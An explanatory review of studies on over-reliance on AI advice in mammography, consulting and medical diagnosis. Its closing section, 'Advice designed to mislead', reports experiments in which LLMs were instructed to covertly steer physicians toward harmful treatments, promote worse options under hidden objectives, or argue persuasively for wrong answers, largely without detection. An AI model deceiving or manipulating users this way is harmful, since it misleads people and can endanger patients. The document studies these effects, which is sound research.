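Most of the wrong advice in the aneurysm experiment was false alarms. When the software fails to mark a cancer, the error is more like the failures in which Skitka's monitor gave no alert.

Researchers studied this problem long before current AI, in computer-aided detection software that placed prompts on suspicious areas of a mammogram. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found that readers using the prompts were less likely to detect cancers the software had missed. Povyakalo and colleagues (2013) found that prompts helped less skilled readers with easier cancers but made the most skilled readers worse at finding difficult ones. By the time Dratsch's experiment appeared, several studies had found that computer-aided detection could impair radiologists' performance (Imaging Technology News, 2023).

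Povyakalo's result suggests that beginners may not always have the most to lose. When a difficult cancer has no prompt, a weak reader would probably have missed it anyway, but a strong reader might have found it alone and could now miss it. Expertise helps a reader who looks closely at a false mark, but it helps much less once the reader has stopped searching the unmarked areas.

A more recent eye-tracking experiment supports that account. Radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detect, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They were also less likely to fix their eyes on the cancers, and looked at them for less time. The researchers could measure reduced checking directly, whereas in Skitka's simulator it was inferred from missed events.

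The readers in the aneurysm experiment might be vulnerable to the same error. Many assumed the manufacturer had designed the software to catch nearly everything and worried little about what it might miss.

### The Swedish screening trial

Experimenters include many cancers and many AI errors so that they have enough of both to analyse. For example, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of examinations with and without cancer, whereas radiologists find about five cancers per 1,000 women in ordinary Swedish screening. An experiment in which 30% of the AI's suggestions are wrong cannot show its net effect in a screening programme, where the error rate may be quite different.

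The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial measured that effect in Sweden's national programme. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to two procedures between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. In the other, software flagged higher-risk scans for extra scrutiny, and lower-risk scans needed only one reader, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. The results below come from Sánchez and from The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

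| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening detected about 29% more cancers in the AI group, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. False alarms hardly increased, although false alarms had strongly swayed beginners in the experiments.

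Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next routine test. They reveal mistakes that nobody noticed at the time, including cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed. The Straits Times reported that the rate was about 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure, but it doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

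The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers, compared with 262 and 93 in the standard group. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

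Earlier detection may explain many of these additional cancers, but others might be overdiagnoses, meaning cancers that would never have caused harm. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Software can raise overall cancer detection even if radiologists do much worse on the cancers it misses. Suppose it flags 90% of cancers and raises radiologists' detection of those by 8 percentage points, while their detection of the other 10% falls by 32 points, as it did in the eye-tracking experiment. Overall detection still rises by 4 points. MASAI cannot show whether anything like this happened, because each woman went through only one of the two procedures, so nobody knows what radiologists would have decided without the software about the women screened with it.

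The trial also changed the workflow and the advice together, replacing two independent readings with a system that gave some scans less human attention and others more. Its result is evidence for that whole arrangement, and a hospital that gave the same software to a single radiologist for every scan might get a different result. MASAI also used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced, so its low false-positive rate may not hold in a clinic that relies on inexperienced radiologists.

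## Consultants and physicians using large language models

Imaging software marks a spot on a scan or proposes a grade, but an LLM writes out an answer with reasons, so the user has a whole argument to judge. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested how management consultants handled such answers from GPT-4, then the most capable model available.

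### GPT-4 at a consulting firm

The 758 participants worked for Boston Consulting Group. Each first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of how to write good prompts.

About half of the consultants (385) worked through up to 18 tasks on designing and selling a new shoe, such as listing ideas, segmenting the market and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 did this kind of work well. The other 373 received a single business case, which the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would fail without substantial human guidance. These consultants had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed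 the answer.

| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average grade out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

Accuracy was 13.9 percentage points lower with GPT-4 alone than in the unaided group, and 24.5 points lower with GPT-4 and the overview. Because the unaided group worked on the same brand case, these drops measure the harm from wrong advice. If GPT-4 pointed every user to the wrong brand, about one in six of the consultants who would have been right without help ended up wrong with GPT-4 alone, and nearly three in ten did in the overview group.

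These results can't be used to calculate a break-even accuracy, because the shoe tasks were graded for quality rather than as right or wrong. The size of the loss also depends on the researchers' decision to look for a case that consultants would do well and GPT-4 badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time, which left a lot of room for accuracy to fall. The results also don't show how often consultants meet such cases in their work, because the researchers tested only one.

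Lack of motivation is a weaker explanation here than it was for Skitka's students, because the consultants' results could affect their bonuses and the top fifth had their performance reported to their supervisors.

The overview group did best on the shoe tasks and worst on the brand case, although its difference from the other GPT-4 group on the brand case was significant only at the 10% level. This group was also the fastest. Lessons in prompting may have made these consultants more willing to hand the analysis to GPT-4, but the experiment did not test why they did worse on the brand case.

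On the shoe tasks, consultants who had scored in the bottom half on the first task improved the most with GPT-4. Part of that difference is probably chance, since people who happen to do badly once usually score closer to the average the next time. Other studies cited in the paper disagree about who benefits. Choi and Schwarcz found that AI helped the weakest law students enormously on exams, while the strongest did worse with it. Otis and colleagues found the reverse among small-scale entrepreneurs in Kenya, where high performers benefited from AI-generated advice and low performers tended to do worse when they followed it.

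### Why the wrong answer was hard to recognise

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between what AI can and cannot do a "jagged technological frontier". AI may be able to do only one of two tasks that seem equally hard to a person. Users therefore can't judge an LLM's competence at one task from how well it does another, the way they usually would with a colleague. The models of 2023 were good at generating ideas but could make mistakes in basic arithmetic, and their developers offered little guidance on what to use them for.

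The errors were also well written. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, writes in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs* that they exploited GPT-4's blind spots to get "a wrong, but convincing, answer". In the brand case, graders who had not been told the right answer scored each recommendation for coherence and persuasiveness. Wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored about 7 out of 10, while right ones written without it scored about 6.

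According to MIT Sloan, Dell'Acqua wants managers to keep the frontier in mind because even highly skilled workers found it hard to see. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because each consultant worked on only one side of the frontier and never had to sort tasks into those that suited GPT-4 and those that didn't. The researchers did observe that many consultants given a task that didn't suit GPT-4 relied on it anyway, even though they had interviews that contradicted its output.

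### What has changed since 2023

GPT-4's failure on the brand case is weak evidence about later models. The researchers designed the case around GPT-4's weaknesses as of April 2023. Even then, Mollick writes, they struggled to find a task that it would fail and skilled consultants would reliably get right. The published version of the paper describes the frontier as expanding, so a newer model could give a consultant the right brand.

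Better models give wrong answers less often, but that does not by itself reduce how much a wrong answer worsens people's decisions. Researchers can measure this effect with newer models by inserting errors themselves instead of searching for tasks that the model fails. The trials by Qazi described below do this.

Later studies also show more clearly that a capable model does not automatically make its user more capable. The best-known example comes from medicine.

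### Physicians who scored lower than their LLM

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been made public, so GPT-4 could not have learned them in training. All the physicians could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4.

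For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then named the most likely one and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored every part, so the overall score measures the quality of the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis.

Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, but the interval is wide, from 2 to 30, because GPT-4 ran through the six cases only three times.

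Physicians with access to GPT-4 could thus have improved their scores considerably by copying its answers, provided they got the same answers as the researchers. They may not have, because the researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, while the physicians had no training and could type whatever they liked. Every physician whose transcript survived used GPT-4, but some may have asked about a single detail and never seen a full diagnosis. Others may have seen the right diagnosis and rejected it. Only the rejections are under-reliance in the strict sense, and the scores don't distinguish them from cases in which physicians never obtained the right advice. Counting the transcripts in which the right diagnosis appeared would help separate the two.

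Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and scoring but changed how physicians worked with GPT-4. The 70 physicians pasted the whole case into a custom version of GPT-4, which produced its own analysis, listed where it agreed and disagreed with theirs, and criticised each diagnosis. One group saw GPT-4's analysis before answering, and the other answered first.

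| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reference sources only | 75% |
| Physician answers first, then sees GPT-4's analysis | 82% |
| Physician sees GPT-4's analysis first | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% |

Both ways of using GPT-4 led to higher scores than the reference sources, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Everett and colleagues attribute the gain to the workflow rather than a better model, since GPT-4 alone scored about as well as it had in Goh's trial. That is plausible, but the new system changed several things at once. It made sure that physicians saw a full analysis and gave them reasons to reconsider their own, and either change could have produced the gain.

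Physicians in the group that answered first gave answers both before and after the advice, so their scores show how often it helped and hurt. On the final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose in 52 cases, by a total of 102 points, and fell in 12 (about 8%), by a total of 13 points. Advice from an LLM that outscores physicians can therefore still lead them to give up something they had right.

In a sample of these cases, GPT-4's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's own diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when GPT-4 did. The answers that the physician had pasted in seem to have influenced the analysis. This was an unexpected drawback of having physicians answer first, because an analysis that repeats their diagnoses is less likely to catch their mistakes.

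In a separate 2025 trial, Goh and colleagues studied decisions about treatment and care rather than diagnosis. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and did not outperform GPT-4 alone.

### Forty-four physicians and three planted errors

The LLM was mostly right in Goh's and Everett's trials. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) examines what happens when the LLM is wrong. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

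Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The errors were meant to simulate mistakes an LLM might make by accident, not attempts to steer physicians towards a diagnosis that served somebody's interests. The scoring closely followed Goh's.

| Measure | Clean advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
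|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the 14-point difference runs from 8.3 to 19.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with so few physicians.

These averages cover all six cases, although the advice differed in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. Scores varied much more in the group whose advice contained errors (a standard deviation of 30.5, against 19.7), as expected if physicians did well on some cases and badly on others. The effect on physicians who read the flawed advice was probably larger, because only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

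Qazi's result shows that an LLM's errors can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. The study could not measure whether the training helped, because every participant had received it.

### The missing group

*Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's preregistered plan in the AEA RCT Registry, lists two groups, both with access to ChatGPT. The 14 points therefore measure how much worse participants did with flawed advice than with error-free advice. A hospital deciding whether to introduce ChatGPT also needs to know how both compare with no advice, which the trial did not test.

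As with Dratsch's mammograms, the trial did not measure how physicians would have scored without advice, so it doesn't show how much clean advice helped or how much flawed advice hurt. Suppose that on the three cases with planted errors, physicians scored 85% with clean advice and 57% with flawed advice, a gap of 28 points. If they would have scored 60% alone, clean advice raised their score by 25 points and flawed advice lowered it by 3, so ChatGPT would help on balance as long as it was right more than about 11% of the time. If they would have scored 80% alone, clean advice raised their score by 5 points and flawed advice lowered it by 23, so ChatGPT would have to be right more than about 82% of the time to help.

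The 74% that Goh's physicians scored without GPT-4 cannot stand in for the missing no-advice score in Qazi's trial, because Goh's physicians were American and trained differently, and the cases may have differed in difficulty. But other studies show that wrong advice can leave clinicians worse off than no advice. Biased models had this effect in Jabbour's experiment with chest X-rays, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed diagnostic accuracy significantly below the baseline. Wrong advice therefore probably left the physicians in Qazi's trial worse off than no advice would have, although nobody measured the loss.

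Evidence from real clinics is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had received an LLM's assessment of their patients with notes by physicians who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which the researchers took as evidence that physicians had not simply adopted the LLM's conclusions. But similar notes could also mean that the LLM mostly agreed with what physicians would have written anyway. Without cases in which the LLM was known to be wrong, the comparison can't rule out that physicians would accept its errors.

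### Whether to call it automation bias

Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the ordinary effect of inaccurate information, which also occurs when people consult other people. For example, a physician may well make a worse diagnosis after getting a wrong opinion from a respected colleague.

The trial fits part of the definition of automation bias, because the physicians had access to contrary information. They had the patient's history, examination findings, test results and their normal reference sources, and many still ended up with worse answers. But the term also implies that people give a computer's output more weight than they would give the same words from someone else. Qazi's trial could not test this, because all the advice came from ChatGPT.

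The researchers' planned measure adds to the problem because it doesn't distinguish automation bias from the effect of wrong information from any source. In their AEA RCT Registry entry, they planned to treat a larger gap between the groups' scores as stronger automation bias, but a textbook with three misprinted pages would also produce a gap.

Adding a group with no advice would separate the gain from the loss, but it would not settle this dispute. That requires a human adviser for comparison. Researchers could randomly assign physicians to four groups, all working on the same cases:

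| Physicians are told the advice comes from | Advice on three of the six cases |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Correct |
| ChatGPT | Wrong |
| An experienced colleague | Correct |
| An experienced colleague | Wrong |

The wording of the advice would be identical under both names. What matters is how far scores fall between correct and wrong advice under each name:

effect of the source = (fall in score with ChatGPT) − (fall in score with the colleague)

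If wrong advice lowers physicians' scores by 14 points whether it is attributed to ChatGPT or to a colleague, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right about the trial. If it lowers scores by 14 points when attributed to ChatGPT but by 6 when attributed to a colleague, the 8-point difference comes from physicians' belief that the advice is from a computer.

In this experiment, physicians might follow ChatGPT more simply because they think it is more accurate than the colleague, which could be reasonable. Telling every group that its adviser has the same record of accuracy would reduce this difference in perceived accuracy. Because every group reads the same wording, the experiment also cannot measure whether an LLM's writing is unusually persuasive. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely with generative models, but found no study that had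 tested this directly. Two more groups could receive advice that a physician actually wrote, some of it correct and some wrong, to test whether the LLM's prose makes a difference.

The experiment would also have to be much larger. Qazi and colleagues planned for 50 physicians, 25 in each of two groups, which was enough to detect an 8-point difference between the groups. Detecting an 8-point difference between two drops in score would take roughly four times as many physicians, or about 200.

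The available evidence leans towards the objectors, but little of it concerns physicians. Pearson's participants followed guidance on faces about as often whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. Jabbour's clinicians did receive advice from an imaginary colleague, but on only one case each. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* cites research in which physicians were more likely to accept correct diagnostic suggestions than to reject incorrect ones, a pattern people could show with any adviser who is usually right.

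Two experiments reported in Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) also fit Qazi's interpretation. In both, doctors trusted an AI's classifications of patients over evidence they had gathered themselves. In one, the treatment they were assessing had no effect. This is closer to automation bias as defined, since the doctors had contrary information. But showing that the AI label was responsible would require evidence that doctors give the same classifications less weight when they come from a person.

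Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or suggestion one sees, whoever supplied it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI in pathology, treats anchoring and automation bias as separate effects and stresses the need to measure one without the other. A physician who read ChatGPT's recommendation before forming a view could have anchored on it without particularly trusting computers.

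The dispute affects the choice of remedy. If physicians defer to advice because it comes from a computer, a hospital could try to change their attitude to the software. If they respond to wrong information the same way whatever its source, the hospital would do better to reduce the software's errors or make them easier to notice. Until a study compares the software with a human adviser, "over-reliance" is the safer term for Qazi's result because it doesn't imply a cause.

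### A traffic light for each recommendation

In the follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make errors easier to notice. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, everyone saw deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a percentage and a coloured light for each case.

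To set the light, the researchers asked three LLMs from different companies to rate their confidence in each recommendation, then averaged the ratings. The LLMs were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, according to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT had scored 90% on the tests, an average confidence of 85% would give a red light and 95% an orange one.

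ChatGPT's general record is the same for every case, so it can make physicians more or less willing to accept advice but doesn't help them identify which recommendations to doubt. If the light turns red more often for wrong recommendations than for right ones, physicians can use it to do that. In principle, it could therefore help them reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more right advice.

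Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That figure pools the three cases with errors and the three without, so it doesn't show whether physicians rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice, or did both.

A comparison with the first trial suggests that at least part of the improvement came from physicians rejecting wrong advice. If all of it had come from the correct recommendations, scores on those three cases would have had to rise by 15.2 points. Physicians who received error-free advice in the first trial already averaged 84.9%, which left room for only 15.1. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different participants. The colour rule also supports this interpretation. Green required an average of 100%, so even sound recommendations could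 easily get an orange light, which limited how much the signal could reassure physicians about correct advice compared with how much it could warn them about wrong advice.

The signal could also have done some harm that is hidden in the average. A rise of 20 points on the cases with errors and a fall of 4.8 points on the others would also average 7.6 points. The fall would happen if physicians became suspicious of sound recommendations that had red or orange lights. In a hospital where ChatGPT is nearly always right, the signal would then do more harm than good, even though it looked useful in a trial where half the advice was wrong.

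Each group's average scores for the two kinds of case would resolve the question. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists a comparison by colour among the trial's secondary aims. That would help, but colour doesn't reliably show whether an answer is correct, because the three LLMs can be confident about a wrong one. Qazi and colleagues have promised to release the participants' data when the article is published, which should let other researchers compare the two kinds of case themselves.

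Every physician who saw the light also saw ChatGPT's general record, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Once again, no physicians worked without an LLM, so those who saw the signals may still have done worse than they would have alone.

The traffic light may also have worked better in the study than it would in a clinic, because the errors were planted. The researchers altered ChatGPT's recommendations to include mistakes it would not otherwise have made, and then asked GPT-5.1 and two other LLMs how confident they were in the result. An LLM can probably spot an error more easily if it would not have made that error itself. In a clinic, the errors would be ChatGPT's own, and one of the three LLMs judging them would be the same model. The other two might share its mistake if they had learned from similar material. Physicians would then see an orange or even a green light beside a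 wrong diagnosis, which could make them more likely to accept it than if they had seen no light.

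## Advice designed to mislead

Qazi and colleagues planted errors that imitated an LLM's accidental mistakes. Someone who controls an LLM could make it give wrong advice on purpose, for example to sell a drug. These deliberate errors may do more harm than the same number of accidental ones, because that person can choose which cases the LLM gets wrong, have it back each wrong answer with reasons, and keep the rest of its advice accurate enough to earn trust.

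### How a deliberate error differs from an accident

Berger and colleagues found that AI often makes errors on cases that people also find hard. People would therefore have got many of the cases with accidental errors wrong even without the AI's advice. An attacker can instead put errors on cases that people would have got right.

The earlier formula for the loss, L = h × (1 − RSR), gives a rough estimate of the difference between harder and easier cases. Suppose people give up a right answer 35% of the time when the advice contradicts it. In Berger's data, people working alone got 47% of the harder cases and 71% of the easier ones right. At those rates, wrong advice would lower their accuracy by about 16 points on harder cases and about 25 points on easier ones. The real difference is probably smaller, because people are likely to keep their own answer more often when the case is easy.

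Someone who plants errors deliberately can also put them where they do the most harm. It may be reasonable not to check a system that is right 99% of the time if its errors occur at random, but it is dangerous if someone has put them in decisions that could kill a patient.

Wrong advice is harder to reject when it comes with supporting reasons. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without an LLM. Their accuracy was 70.8% without it and 82.6% with it. The table shows how they responded when they disagreed with the LLM.

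| LLM's answer | Physician switched to right advice (RAIR) | Physician kept a right answer against wrong advice (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| No supporting citation | 34% | 92% |
| Supporting citation | 77% | 35% |

Physicians almost always rejected wrong advice that had no citation, but followed it about two-thirds of the time when it had one. The citation may not explain the whole difference, because the questions on which the LLM had a citation may have differed in other ways. When a system isn't designed to mislead and finds support more easily for right answers than for wrong ones, a citation can be a useful sign that an answer is right. It is no longer useful if someone attaches support to every wrong answer.

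Fluent explanations can have a similar effect. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people used an AI dermatology tool. Persuasive explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the tool whether or not it was right, though the effect was much weaker among people with clinical training. A tool that offers evidence without a verdict might reduce the problem, but whoever selects the evidence can still present only one side.

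### Quiz takers and their persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured the gain from honest persuasion and the loss from deceptive persuasion on the same questions. Of the 1,242 participants, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some took it alone, while the others discussed each question in a live chat with either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from 2024.

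The partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer to each question. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they had argued for. The quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. The gains and losses below are percentage-point differences from that baseline.

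| Partner | Accuracy when the partner argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the partner argued for the wrong answer | Gain | Loss | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 7.8 | 7.8 | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 12.2 | 15.1 | 55% |

Random assignment made the questions in the two accuracy columns equally difficult on average, so both columns can be compared with the same baseline. Dratsch's mammograms and Qazi's cases had no such baseline.

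Claude influenced people more than the paid humans did, whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one, and the difference was greater for wrong answers. Claude's misleading advice lowered accuracy by about three points more than its correct advice raised it, but with standard errors of 2.6 and 2.0 points, that three-point gap could be due to chance.

Like the dermatologist in the first example, people had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, so a larger loss wouldn't mean that they believed lies more readily than truths. Claude's honest arguments corrected a net four in ten of the answers people would have got wrong alone, while its deceptive arguments overturned a net two in ten of those they would have got right.

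Liu and colleagues also report that quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it. This figure overstates Claude's influence, because people working alone chose the wrong answer nearly 30% of the time.

A follow-up used another LLM, DeepSeek v3, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Participants' accuracy was 75.3% on their own, 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for the right answer, and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one. The loss of 17.5 points was more than twice the gain of 8.3, so DeepSeek would have to argue for the right answer about 68% of the time for participants to do as well as they did alone.

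Claude wrote about 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for human persuaders, and used more words that express complete certainty. Quiz takers were more likely to follow persuaders who used more of these words. Nobody varied the wording separately, so those persuaders may simply have made better arguments.

At the first question of the quiz, people chose the answer Claude argued for about 13 percentage points more often than the answer a human argued for, but this lead fell by about a point with each further question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After people had remained at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, the overall rate at which they followed its advice fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

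Claude argued for the wrong answer on about half the questions, which gave quiz takers several chances to catch it. An adviser that misled people on one question in a hundred would give them far fewer chances, and its accurate advice in between would give them reasons to trust it.

### Physicians steered towards harmful decisions

The quiz takers knew that their partner might mislead them, and few could have been experts on every question. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested experts who had no such warning. The study is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

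Its participants were 225 physicians from 42 countries who treat patients in neurocritical care, which is intensive care for serious brain conditions. They made diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with the help of an LLM. Without knowing it, each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions. One set told the model to steer them towards correct options, and the other towards harmful ones. Experts had agreed on which options were correct and which were harmful.

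| Result | Steered towards correct options | Steered towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

The percentages are based on 2,485 decisions that the steering targeted. The adjusted difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes gives the rates of harmful decisions more precisely as 49.4% and 2.0%.

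Both conditions involved AI advice, so the 58-point gap in correct decisions, like the gap in Qazi's trial, doesn't measure only the loss from misleading advice. But the specialists steered toward the harmful option chose it about half the time. It is hard to believe they would have chosen it that often working alone in their own field, so the advice probably caused most of those decisions.

Under harmful steering, some physicians seem to have abandoned the correct option without accepting the harmful one. Assuming no decision counted as both correct and harmful, 26% of decisions under harmful steering were neither correct nor harmful, compared with 15% under correct steering.

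Hudes writes that only two of the 225 physicians detected the manipulation. In the preprint's more cautious wording, two physicians "reported suspecting" systematic steering or manipulation. Of the 190 who made a harmful decision, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI. The other 49, about a quarter, did report something odd, though they may have noticed it only afterwards. Almost none concluded that the AI was steering them.

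More experienced physicians had no clear advantage. In the aneurysm experiment, by contrast, the software's false alarms did not sway neuroradiologists, who could compare each mark with the scan. Unlike that software, an LLM in a conversation can respond to a physician's doubts. If it also persuades the physician to accept a wrong diagnosis, the physician may then choose a treatment that seems reasonable because it fits that diagnosis.

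Physicians coped better with poor advice that was not designed to mislead them. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI system for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The system's recommendations improved on doctors' original decisions overall but were much worse in complex cases. The researchers gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. They would have chosen it only 31.8% of the time if they had followed every recommendation.

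This contrast is consistent with deliberate steering being harder to resist than accidental error, but doesn't prove that it is. The cases were different, and the sepsis physicians saw recommendations rather than having a conversation. A proper test would give two groups the same cases and the same wrong answers, with an LLM arguing for the answers in one group and only stating them in the other.

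### Misleading advisers that people found helpful

Laypeople also failed to recognise when an AI was steering their everyday decisions. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment that Sahand Sabour and colleagues published in *PNAS*. The 233 participants considered financial choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones. Participants rated the options before and after consulting an AI adviser.

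One of the three AI advisers was neutral, and the other two had a hidden objective to promote a worse option. The misleading advisers made the odds that people would prefer the worse option roughly five to eight times as high. The shift was up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones.

Even so, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called the two misleading advisers helpful in the financial decisions, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. A company relying on user ratings to find bad advice would see a somewhat lower score, which could have many innocent explanations. The ratings would be even less informative if the adviser misled people only occasionally.

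### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who are unsure of an answer can decline to give one. In a hospital, that might mean asking a colleague or ordering another test before acting. This protects them from wrong advice only if they still do it when an AI offers an answer.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that the LLM giving the advice almost always got wrong. In the first four experiments, participants with access to AI could choose whether to ask for its advice on each question. In the fifth (Study 4), the advice appeared automatically.

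| Study | Declined to answer without AI | Declined to answer with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 44% | 3% |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

People with AI also gave fewer correct answers. In Study 3, with no money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 11%. This measure understates the damage because it counts "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. If the published shares cover all the questions, including those people declined to answer, the share of wrong answers rose from 40% to 87%.

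The payments in the experiment show why that distinction matters. A correct answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents, and declining to answer cost nothing. On the same assumption, participants in Study 3 who had money at stake lost an average of about 3 cents over six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. The break-even formula would not capture most of this difference. It would have the same problem in medicine, where a doctor who admits to being unsure may do far less harm than one who acts on a wrong answer.

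Participants were also more confident with AI. In Study 2, when no money was at stake, their average confidence rating was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Paying participants for accuracy helped somewhat in Study 3, reducing requests for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six and raising the share of correct answers with AI from 11% to 16%. People with AI still declined to answer far less often than people without it.

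Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that. When the researchers gave the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. Someone who expects an AI to be right more often than not has a good reason to answer rather than decline.

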